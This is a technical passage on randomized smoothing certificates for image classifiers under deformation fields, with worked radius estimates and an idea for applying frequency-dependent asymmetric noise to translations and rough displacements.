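No smoothing method from 2025 or 2026 appears to certify general displacement fields. Recent work has mostly added noise to pixel colours. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies the answers of models that take pictures and text. It reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough, with little loss of radius. If DeformRS used 1,000 samples instead of 100,000 and 95% of them gave the chosen label, its radius would shrink by about 11%. The largest possible radius would fall from 3.81σ to 2.46σ.

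*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise of a different size for each input coordinate, which makes the certified region longer in the directions with more noise. This could suit smooth deformations if the field is described by all its cosine waves and the low-frequency waves get more noise than the high-frequency ones.

Suppose every wave gets enough noise to move each pixel independently by 1.4 pixels per coordinate, but the translation component gets more, so that the whole picture moves by 2 pixels per coordinate. If p_A is 0.95 and p_B is 0.05, the certified region includes translations of up to 3.3 pixels and rough fields with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 2.3. Without the extra translation noise, the region would include translations of only up to 0.08 pixel at the same probabilities. The network would have to recognise pictures that are both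 shifted and scrambled, and the certificate would still apply only to deformations of the original picture.
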